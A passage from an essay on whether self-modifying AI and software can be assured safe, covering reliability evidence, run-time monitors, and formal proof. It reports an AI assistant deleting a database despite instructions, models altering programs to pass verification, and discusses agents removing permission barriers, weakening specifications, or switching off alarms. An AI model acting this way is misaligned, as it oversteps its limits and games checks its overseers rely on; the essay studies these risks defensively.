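More evidence about A can then even increase the number of clean miles B needs. If A has driven 10 billion clean miles, the same formula requires about 112 million from B, more than if A had never existed. The cause is the 5% doubt about the change. A very long clean record suggests that A is nearly perfect, and the assessor has not ruled out that a nearly perfect version could have a bad successor. The most pessimistic reading of the assessor's beliefs assigns the doubt to that case, and each further clean mile on A makes the case more likely. A change to an excellent version also has far more room to do harm than good.

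The result therefore depends heavily on the confidence that B is no worse. For a bug fix, Salako and colleagues would base that confidence on how often fixes have reduced reliability in similar systems with similar approval procedures. A self-modifying system makes many edits, so its operators could collect such statistics quickly if they knew which edits had reduced reliability, but they cannot measure rare failures in a short time. If the system has changed its editing procedure, its earlier edits are no longer a fair sample.

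The evidence so far gives little reason to assume that agents' edits are harmless. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes reports of declining safety after changes to models, memory, tools and workflows. SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, completed 39.5% of tasks unsafely before it modified itself and 55.3% afterwards. An assessor who claims 95% confidence that an edited agent is "no worse than before" therefore needs a specific reason, even though such cases don't show that every edit does harm.

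Recent statistical work has not established how much safety evidence survives a software change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studies a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In its example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, but the paper keeps the car's software fixed and leaves updates to future work. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates worst-case probabilities of future failure-free operation, but its model also assumes a constant probability of failure.

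*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes papers from 2022 and 2024 that carry evidence across changes to a vehicle. The 2022 paper assumes that the change is an improvement, and the 2024 paper requires prior confidence that the software has no faults. Salako and Muhammad show that coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use them cautiously. For instance, if a log doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers, an assessor can't make up for it just by assuming the worst. Salako and Muhammad suggest that developers should ideally log the software version with every decision. A self-modifying system would also need this so that anyone could tell which hours of operation belong to which version.

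### Isolating the part that changes

If a change cannot affect the rest of a system, safety evidence about the rest remains valid. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions in simple, separate subsystems, on separate hardware if possible, or at least behind hardware protection that stops one program from altering another's memory. Change impact analysis can then stop at the boundary. A self-modifying system can meet this condition only if it cannot alter the boundary, since an agent that can edit its own permissions can remove the barrier.

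Designers can go further and restrict what a change may do. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent monitor that can trigger a safety action, such as shutting down a reactor. The new system fails dangerously only when the old one would also have failed, so it should be no worse whatever the old failure rate was, though they allow for rare exceptions. This argument would fit a system that could only add conditions for shutting itself down, and its operators could keep nearly all their old safety evidence. The argument works less well for an aircraft, which cannot safely shut down in flight.

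More often, designers want a fixed monitor for an AI that can change freely. Suppose the monitor has faced 30,000 dangerous situations and caught them all. Applied to situations instead of hours, the 3/t rule gives an upper bound of one miss in 10,000. According to Littlewood and Strigini in 1993, UK nuclear guidance didn't allow anyone to assume a better figure than that for safety-critical software. But the 30,000 situations came from the old AI. If the new version makes different mistakes, those situations are no longer representative, even though the monitor hasn't changed. Bishop and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can estimate how effective a monitor is for automated vehicles without reference to the particular vehicle it protects.

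## Is a fixed system always the more predictable one?

Freezing a program keeps its instructions the same, but its behaviour also depends on its inputs and the machine that runs it. A fixed version therefore adds to its safety record only while people keep using it in the same way. If its surroundings change, the old record can be as misleading as the record of a version that no longer runs.

### Ariane 5

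On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded less than a minute into its flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had worked well on the earlier Ariane 4.

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Before launch, an alignment routine determines which way is down and which way is north. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that engineers could resume an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more to realign the system. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but kept it. The board presumed that engineers had thought it unwise to change software that worked.

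The routine calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4's trajectory, the value always fitted. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value became too large. The computer registered an error and shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit, with identical hardware and software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

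Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The reason was not recorded in the source code, so an outside reviewer could easily have missed the assumption. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on it. According to the board, a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault.

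The accident is a weak argument for self-modifying software, because an ordinary edit by a person would have prevented it. It does show that a change impact analysis has to cover changes in how software is used as well as changes in its code. The software's behavior was also entirely repeatable. Both units failed in the same way, and the program failed again when investigators ran it with the real trajectory. They published their explanation within seven weeks of the accident. The failure was predictable in principle, but nobody had run the program under the new conditions.

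### A surgical risk score that went out of date

Ariane 5's surroundings changed in a single step that everyone knew about, but medical models can lose accuracy more gradually. EuroSCORE, a formula published in 1999, estimates a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery from facts such as age and kidney function. Its developers derived it from operations in 1995 and used the same data for a more refined "logistic" version, published in 2003. A doctor can work out the score by hand, which makes EuroSCORE an extreme case of readable, static software.

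In *EuroSCORE II*, Samer Nashef and colleagues (2012) tested the original EuroSCORE, a formula for predicting deaths after heart surgery, on more than 22,000 patients who had surgery in 2010. The logistic version predicted that 7.57% would die, about twice the 3.9% who did. Heart surgery had become safer while the formula stayed the same. The score could still distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones fairly well.

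The error could also hide bad care. If a hospital with typical patients lost 6% of them, its death rate would be lower than the old formula predicted but 50% higher than the actual average. Nashef and colleagues published new coefficients, which people could examine before adopting them.

A score that updated itself every month would have followed the fall in deaths sooner. But if it learned from one hospital whose care was getting worse, its predictions would gradually rise to match the extra deaths, hiding the decline. Hospitals can avoid both problems by keeping the formula fixed, comparing its predictions with actual deaths, and having people approve a new version when the two diverge. This works only if somebody collects the outcomes and there are enough of them to reveal a divergence. Deaths after heart surgery are common enough, but failures of a reactor protection system are too rare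 for this method.

### Frozen weights can give different answers

Ariane's software and EuroSCORE at least gave the same output for the same input, which language models often do not, even when their weights are frozen. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer.

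Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested this by giving one model, Qwen3-235B, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Once two answers differ by one token, the model continues from different text, so the answers can diverge further.

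The cause begins with rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A language model adds up a huge number of products for every token, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a small rounding difference can change which one it picks.

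Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, one core of the graphics chip can calculate each sum from start to finish. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts, which changes the order of addition. If the server receives exactly the same set of requests again, it produces exactly the same answers. This rules out the common explanation that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive.

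Adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size fixes this. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the time to process 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with an improved version of one component. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for the Thinking Machines version. Operators can therefore get repeatable output if they accept slower processing.

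An investigator who wants to reproduce a model's output needs more than an archived copy of its weights. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different chip or software version may change the result. Unless the system was set up so that the grouping of requests doesn't affect the output, the investigator would also need to know how the server had grouped them. If the operator used a temperature above zero, the record must include the random seed.

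Repeatability is also a narrower property than predictability. A model that always gives the same answer to a question may give a very different answer when the question is reworded.

### How consistently do AI agents behave?

Small differences matter more for an agent, because an early choice of tool or web page affects every later step. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this at Princeton University with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also used the 26 tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service, that an earlier audit had found free of errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

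Their measure of outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. Over both sets of tasks, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives scores from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent would score 0.6, for example, if it were unanimous on three eighths of the tasks and split four to one on the rest. (These scores correct an earlier version of the study, which gave zero to every task with mixed results.)

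Consistency is a poor guide to quality. In Princeton University's *Benchmark* results for GAIA, the least accurate agent solved 12.9% of tasks and the most accurate solved 79.2%, yet both scored 0.84 for outcome consistency. The weaker agent was consistent mainly because it nearly always failed. Consistency also depends on the type of work. On Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model scores 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on the more structured τ-bench for combined consistency, which covers the agent's actions and costs as well as outcomes.

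Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order, so an auditor who examined one successful run could not predict the sequence of steps in the next. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to solve a problem. Nearly all the agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed data formats. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, with agents keeping between 66% and 100% of their original accuracy on GAIA.

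The study uses "predictability" more narrowly than an auditor would, to mean how well an agent can judge its own success. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but not consistently better at identifying which tasks they had got wrong. One test picks a success and a failure at random and checks whether the agent was more confident about the success. Random confidence scores would pass half the time. The agent with the highest overall accuracy, 80%, passed only 54% of the time, so its confidence would be almost useless for deciding which answers a person should check.

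Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Some of the variation may come from outside the models, because GAIA tasks use the live web and some models do not let users set the temperature to zero. The researchers also tried only one harness per set of tasks. Even so, none of these agents modified itself, so the results show how much the behaviour of an unchanged system can vary.

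This variation makes the effects of a change harder to detect. An agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time has a 16% chance of passing a test one day and failing it the next, even if nothing changed. If the agent had edited its own prompt overnight, a tester might wrongly blame the edit. The agent might also pass by luck after a harmful edit. Testers therefore need repeated runs before and after each edit. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that rankings of agents vary with the sample of tasks, their mix of difficulty and the judge. For systems that act or keep memory, it recommends also evaluating how well they recover from errors and how well people can control them.

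### Adaptive control in flight

Adaptive flight controllers are the opposite case, because they change in use but follow a rule engineers can read. An aircraft needs larger movements of its control surfaces in thin air than in dense air, so engineers usually calculate suitable gains in advance for each speed and altitude, and the controller looks them up. This was difficult for the X-15, a US rocket plane flown from 1959 to 1968, because it travelled at up to six times the speed of sound and climbed to the edge of space.

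Honeywell's MH-96 controller, which flew on the third X-15, set its own gains. It raised the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, and lowered it if the oscillation grew. This kept the controls as responsive as possible without a table of precalculated values. The MH-96 also used small thrusters at altitudes where the air was too thin for the control surfaces to work well. In August 1963, Joe Walker flew this aircraft to 354,200 feet, the highest flight of the X-15 programme.

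On 15 November 1967, during the climb on the aircraft's 65th flight, electrical interference from an onboard experiment disturbed the control system. The pilot, Michael Adams, apparently misread an instrument that could display either of two quantities, and let the nose drift until the aircraft was flying sideways. It went into a spin at five times the speed of sound and came out at about 118,000 feet, but the MH-96 then drove the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. While this continued, the controller could not lower its gain as the air grew denser. The aircraft pitched more and more violently until it broke up, killing Adams.

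The accident board attributed the loss of control mainly to distraction, the misread instrument and possible vertigo, with the electrical fault adding to the pilot's workload. The adaptive controller probably removed the last chance of recovery, though it did not start the accident. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Zachary Dydek, Anuradha Annaswamy and Eugene Lavretsky simulated an adaptive controller based on later stability theory, and it stayed in control under conditions in which a model of the MH-96 did not. This suggests that the flaw was in the MH-96's design rather than in adaptation itself, although a simulation cannot establish what would have happened on the real flight.

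The earlier flights provided little evidence against a rare failure of this kind. Even if the MH-96 had worked perfectly on all 64, the 3/t rule would have excluded only failure rates above about one in 21 flights.

The controller in NASA's modified F-15 used a neural network that adjusted its weights when the aircraft's response to the pilot differed from a mathematical description of the intended response. The adjustments were meant to reduce the difference. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes (2007) described one series of tests in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project with Adaptation to a Simulated Stabilator Failure*. Stabilators are the F-15's movable horizontal tail surfaces, which help control pitch and roll. If one freezes, a command to raise the nose also rolls the aircraft.

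The researchers simulated a frozen stabilator in flight and had pilots fly in formation with another aircraft, with and without the adaptation. The adaptation generally improved the pitch response but also introduced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which a pilot's corrections keep overshooting and make the movement worse. The pilots could switch off the experiment and return to the aircraft's ordinary controls. Because the tests covered only one simulated failure under controlled conditions, they cannot show how often adaptation would save a damaged aircraft.

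### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance automates the switch to a safe fallback. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller, which may be adaptive, normally runs the system. A monitor repeatedly checks whether a simpler backup controller could still take over safely, and switches to it before that stops being possible. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the simpler controller thoroughly, but can accept weaker evidence about the complex one.

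The monitor has to act before the system becomes unsafe. Suppose an AI drives a car towards a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, and the monitor checks it every half second. The AI can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, and the fallback brakes at 5. In the worst case, the AI accelerates at the full rate until the next check. The car covers 10.25 metres in that time, reaches 21 metres per second, and needs another 44.1 metres (21² divided by twice the braking rate) to stop. The monitor must therefore trigger the fallback if the obstacle is less than about 54 metres away. This calculation depends only on the worst the AI can do in half a second, so it stays the same if the AI rewrites itself.

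The same principle applies to aircraft, though they have more variables. Engineers work out a set of recoverable states, which are combinations of variables such as speed, altitude and attitude from which the simple controller can keep the aircraft within its limits. The monitor prevents the complex controller from taking the aircraft outside that set. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example of a similar approach, with a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's control laws.

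ASTM, an international standards body, published a standard for this approach, F3269, in 2017 and extended it in 2021. The standard covers unmanned and other aircraft that contain functions too complex for conventional verification. It includes an input manager, which checks the data the monitor depends on, as well as the complex function, the monitor, the switch and one or more recovery functions.

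The F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system is a successful example of this method. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The "complex controller" here is the pilot, whom engineers cannot verify line by line as they might verify code. The method works because engineers can express the danger as a distance from the ground, and because one simple manoeuvre usually prevents a crash.

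### Where run-time assurance fails

The calculation for the car assumes a dry road. If a wet road halves the braking rate, the car needs about 98 metres instead of 54, and a monitor that still uses the dry-road figure will intervene too late. A fixed monitor can fail as Ariane 5's software did, when an assumption about its surroundings stops being true. Engineers can assume the worst road, but then the monitor will brake needlessly on dry days, which can itself cause accidents.

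The fallback must also be able to work when the main controller cannot. Ariane 5 had a backup unit and a computer that could switch to it, but both units ran the same program. A different program avoids that problem but may still make the same assumptions about the vehicle. On a badly damaged aircraft, a simple controller designed for an intact one might be unable to recover from any state. Run-time assurance would then offer the least protection in the situation where adaptation is most valuable.

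Other systems have a safe fallback, but nobody can write down when to use it. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Replit's AI assistant deleted a database despite instructions not to. A monitor can block that action, but it is much harder to write a rule that catches every incorrect refund or harmful piece of medical advice. In the Princeton tests on τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and the researchers used another language model to find them. A language model can also monitor an agent in use, but it isn't a simple, verified monitor, and it may miss the same mistakes as the agent it checks.

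Some of these problems arise because limits that were correct at approval later went out of date. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, point out that certification often assumes that engineers can identify a finite set of hazards in advance and that these hazards will not change during the system's life. They propose that an autonomous system should keep checking whether it is still within its certified bounds. It would compare a "self model", which describes its parts and their expected behaviour, with a "safety model" derived from the original safety case. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reported only 10 times, the system could stop relying on it and alert an operator.

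Such a system would detect that it was leaving the conditions it was approved for and try to prevent further harm, but it would not reapprove itself for the new ones. In a self-modifying system, the self model would have to change with every edit. Otherwise, the check would rely on a model of a version that was no longer running.

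## Can anyone prove what a program will do after it rewrites itself?

A monitor enforces only the limits that engineers worked out beforehand, and tests cover only a sample of the situations a system will meet. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input. If a self-modifying system could prove each new version safe before running it, its operators would not have to restart their count of failure-free hours after every edit. No general method can produce such proofs for all programs, but engineers have proved a good deal about particular programs, including some that rewrite themselves.

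### Rice's theorem

The halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish on a given input, limits what general methods can prove. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm answers this correctly in every case. Suppose an algorithm H did. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would finish when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if H's answer is "yes" and stopping if it is "no". When D is given its own text, it finishes exactly when H's answer is that it will not, so H is wrong in at least one case.

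In 1953, Henry Rice extended this result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines, which a computer can check by counting.

The proof shows that a checker for any such property could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it ever opens an aircraft's thrust reversers in flight. For any program X and input w, we can write a new program that runs X on w and, if that run finishes, opens the reversers whatever the sensors show. The new program is unsafe exactly when X finishes on w, so checking its safety would determine whether X halts. If the property is one that a silent program lacks, such as always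 giving an answer, the same construction works with a second step that satisfies the property.

Rice's theorem applies equally to static and self-modifying software. It causes little trouble in avionics because engineers there need an argument about one program, not a method for all programs, and they write that program to be analysable. For instance, Holzmann's rule that every loop must have a fixed upper bound excludes loops that might never end.

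### Does safety survive the next edit?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends Rice's theorem to programs that change. It treats self-modification as a computable map, a fixed procedure that takes any program and returns its next version. The result assumes that programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike, that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe and has an unsafe successor, and that at least one safe program has an unsafe successor. Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its status, safe or unsafe, will stay the same after the next modification.

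The proof applies Rice's theorem to whether a program keeps the same status after it rewrites itself. The first condition makes this a property of the program's behaviour, as the theorem requires. The theorem also requires that some programs have the property and others lack it. The silent program has it, and the safe program that turns unsafe does not.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a program's successor will be safe, even when the program itself is known to be safe. The paper's own example shows that this does not follow. In it, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the rewrite deletes every answer except the one for input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all of them, although no algorithm can decide which programs are safe before the rewrite.

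The conclusion does hold under more realistic assumptions. Suppose a program that does nothing counts as safe and stays safe, while another safe program, Q, has an unsafe successor. Let P be a program that runs X on w and, if that run finishes, behaves like Q. P is safe either way, but its successor is safe only if X never finishes. An algorithm that could predict the successor's safety would again solve the halting problem.

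Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, but this is too strong. Each night, a program could add another condition under which the reversers must stay shut. It might never stop changing, yet a short proof would cover all its future versions. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem does not apply if the map allows only a small, fixed set of changes, and counts this restriction as a sacrifice of generality, but high-reliability settings have always required that sacrifice.

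The paper also makes two arguments about the checker. The first is that a checker working in finite time can observe only part of a program's behaviour, so the program can misbehave outside that part. This is correct for a checker that only watches outputs, but a checker can also read the program. Anyone who reads a program consisting of "return 0" can see, without running it, that it returns zero for infinitely many inputs. The second argument is that a supervisor able to check a general AI must be equally general, so it needs a supervisor too. But checking a proof takes far less ability than finding one, so a small, fixed checker can supervise a much more capable system if that system has to supply the proofs.

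The theorems rule out a gate that accepts every safe change, rejects every unsafe one and always reaches a decision. A gate that requires proof of safety keeps out unsafe changes, but it also rejects safe ones when nobody finds a proof in the time allowed. Usually the system only misses an improvement, but if the rejected change would have repaired a dangerous fault, the fault remains.

### Proof-carrying code

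George Necula and Peter Lee described such a gate in 1996. Their example was a packet filter, a small program that picks out the network messages an application wants. A filter runs fastest inside the operating system's kernel, but a faulty or malicious one there could overwrite the kernel's data.

Under their scheme, the kernel's designers publish a safety policy, for example that a filter may use only the memory holding the current packet and a small scratch area. The filter's author uses a theorem prover to show that the machine code obeys the policy, and attaches the proof to the code. Before loading the filter, the kernel works out from the code what must be true for it to obey the policy, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that. The filter then runs at full speed with no further checks.

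Suppose a filter reads byte i of a packet, and the policy requires i to be smaller than the packet's length. If the filter compares the two first and skips the read when i is too large, the proof takes a line or two. If somebody deletes the comparison, the old proof no longer fits, and the kernel will reject the filter unless it comes with a new proof that i is always small enough. Tampering with the code or the proof either makes the check fail or leaves a filter that still satisfies the policy, so the check doesn't depend on who changed the code or why.

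In a self-modifying system, the current version could write the next version along with its proof, and a fixed loader could check both. The system must not be able to edit the loader, the policy or the rules of proof. The proof guarantees only what the policy specifies, so a packet filter that accesses only its own memory may still select the wrong packets.

### Proofs about code that overwrites itself

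Many methods for proving programs correct descend from Hoare logic, in which a prover states what is true before and after each piece of code. For example, if x is 3 before the instruction "add 1 to x", it is 4 afterwards. These methods normally assume that the code in memory stays fixed. In 2007, Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg dropped that assumption and treated instructions as ordinary data, so a statement about the program could also describe its current instructions. They combined this with separation logic, which lets a prover reason about one region of memory without redoing the proofs about other regions. They verified the method with the proof assistant Coq, which checks every step of a proof, and applied it to a series of examples that run on standard processors.

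The old IBM trick for opening a file only once shows how such a proof can work. The prover states that the changing instruction is always either "never jump" or "always jump", and that the file is open whenever the instruction is "always jump". This holds at the start, when the instruction is "never jump". It still holds after the first pass, which opens the file and changes the instruction to "always jump". Later passes leave the file open and the instruction unchanged, so the file is open after every pass if nothing else closes it.

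The prover also needs an accurate description of the processor. Some processors store copies of recent instructions in a cache and may keep running an old copy after the program has overwritten the original. A proof that ignored this could be logically valid but wrong about what the processor will do.

Later tools automate some of the work. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* presents an analyser that extracts memory safety properties from machine code, with a Coq proof that the analyser is correct. Its developers ran it on several of the 2007 examples. Standard analysers cannot handle such programs because they start from a map of the possible paths through the code, which they cannot have if the code can change as it runs.

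*Smocq Formal Verification of Self Modifying Code* (2026) addresses programs that alter parts of single instructions. It gives a detailed proof for a toy program and sketches one for a hot patcher, which repairs software without stopping it. Proofs in this field still cover small programs whose developers knew roughly what code the programs could produce. When an agent invents new skills, the prover has no such description, so each edit needs its own proof.

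### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical system that would find those proofs itself. Its starting software has two parts, an ordinary problem solver that acts on the world and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the starting software, what the designers know about the environment, and the quantity the machine should maximise, called its utility. One axiom might state that the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain signal arrives.

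The searcher tries short programs that build proofs. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier steps, so no invalid step can enter. The searcher looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now would bring higher utility than leaving the software alone. When it finds both, the machine switches. The test is demanding because leaving the software alone includes the option of searching longer and finding something better. Schmidhuber therefore calls each change globally optimal, relative to the axioms.

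The Gödel machine must ignore any improvement if it cannot prove that the change helps. Schmidhuber considers this a small loss because humans "cannot do much either" without a proof. But engineers accept most software improvements based on tests, which is why the Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing.

A Gödel machine would give an auditor a weaker guarantee than Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code. Its proofs concern utility, so if the designers left an alarm out of the utility formula, the machine could switch the alarm off whenever doing so raised utility. It may also replace its own proof searcher, and a later version need not prove anything if the machine has proved that dropping the requirement raises utility. In proof-carrying code, by contrast, the loader stays outside the code it checks.

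### The Löbian obstacle

To justify a new proof searcher, a Gödel machine would have to assess rewrites that the new searcher has not yet found. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined the general problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

Suppose a system acts only when it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. It is designing a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It cannot list everything the successor will do, and can establish only that the successor will have a proof from T that each action is safe. To approve the successor on that basis, the system must prove from T that whatever T proves to be safe really is safe.

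Martin Löb showed in 1955 why this fails. If T is any standard set of axioms strong enough for basic arithmetic, and T proves "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then T already proves S. If T proved that conditional for every S, it would therefore prove every statement, including that 1 equals 2 and that opening the reversers in flight is safe, so its proofs would be useless as a test of safety.

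Löb's argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then S is true". If T proves L, it also proves that it proves L, so it proves S. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves S". By assumption, T also proves "if T proves S, then S is true". Together, these give "if T proves L, then S is true", which is L itself. So T proves L, and therefore S. Kurt Gödel's earlier result that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency is the special case in which S is a contradiction.

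The successor may still be safe despite the obstacle, and people can still verify it using stronger axioms than T. The system could also approve a successor with weaker axioms than its own, but after many generations the axioms might be too weak to prove anything useful. Or it could analyse the successor's code directly, without relying on the successor's reasoning. The simplest solution for an engineer is a fixed checker outside the system that examines the proof for each change, whichever version submits it. No version then has to prove that the next one's reasoning is sound, though people still have to trust T.

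### Contracts around a language model

An agent's behaviour comes largely from a language model, and no one can prove much about what that model will do. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves properties of the surrounding code instead. A planning model writes the agent as a program and gives each language model call a contract, which is a formal condition that the output must meet. The program checks the output and, if the check fails, tries again with details of the error. After five failures, it runs a fallback, which is ordinary code that provably satisfies the contract. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checks the fallbacks and then whether the whole program meets the user's specification. If the program does not meet it, the planning model tries again.

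In one test, the agents had to add annotations to a program to help Dafny verify it. The contract required the program to stay the same apart from the annotations, and the fallback returned the original program. The rule was needed because models sometimes alter a program to make it easier to verify. On one set of problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own broke the rule in 8.1% of cases and legitimately verified 73.7% of the programs. With contracts, there were no violations, and the share of programs legitimately verified rose to 97%.

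The proof holds for any weights, so it remains valid when developers retrain the model, which is true of few other kinds of evidence. Banerjee and colleagues retrained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on mathematical word problems, and its accuracy rose from 53.2% to 66% without violating the contracts.

A program can obey its contract and still do its job poorly. In simulated airline customer service, the same small model broke company policy in 68.4% of conversations on its own, in 25.5% when the planning model improved the agent without formal constraints, and in none when it improved the agent with them. Even with the constraints, the agent resolved only 52.6% of customers' requests. In another test, finding formulas to fit data, the framework failed to produce a verified program in two of 35 cases. The guarantee also holds only if the library functions meet their contracts and the translation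 from Dafny into Python is correct.

### The falling cost of proof

Most software is never formally proved correct because the proofs take too much work. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4* (2009) that proving the correctness of an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code took around 20 person-years. Reverifying the kernel after one large change took one and a half to two person-years, which is too much work to repeat for a system that changes every week.

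AI has made computer-checked proofs much less work to produce. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of a statement about whole numbers that had gone unproved for more than 350 years. Mathematicians had expected the work to take years. Dozens of AI agents, with occasional instructions from one researcher, wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that this took 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. In a later run, 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. They used a third as many tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long, though they started with 47 lemmas (intermediate results) from the first proof.

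Lean checks every step, so people can trust the result without reading 13 million lines or trusting the agents that wrote them. In a self-modifying system, the agent that proposes an edit could therefore also write the proof, even if it were unreliable or dishonest, as long as it could not tamper with the checker or the specification. As proofs get cheaper, a prover can search further on the same budget, so a proof gate will reject fewer good changes. It will still reject any change that cannot be proved safe from the axioms, however large the budget.

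Fermat's theorem was a favourable case because the agents were following a known proof. Nobody knows in advance whether an agent's edit is safe. If the search for a proof fails, the edit may be dangerous, or the proof may just be hard to find.

### What people still have to specify

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people intended. Anthropic therefore used a separate program to confirm that the agents' version of the theorem matched the one in Mathlib, a public library of formal mathematics. Most software has no such reference to compare with. Ariane 5's inertial unit shut down after the overflow because its specification required it to, so engineers could have proved that the unit met its specification and still lost the rocket. Attempting a proof might still have helped, because to show that the value always fitted into 16 bits,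 engineers would have had to write down a limit on the rocket's horizontal velocity, which a reviewer could have compared with the new trajectory.

If an agent can edit the specification as well as the code, it can make its proofs easier by weakening the specification. People therefore need to approve every change to the specification, even if an automatic gate approves changes to the code.

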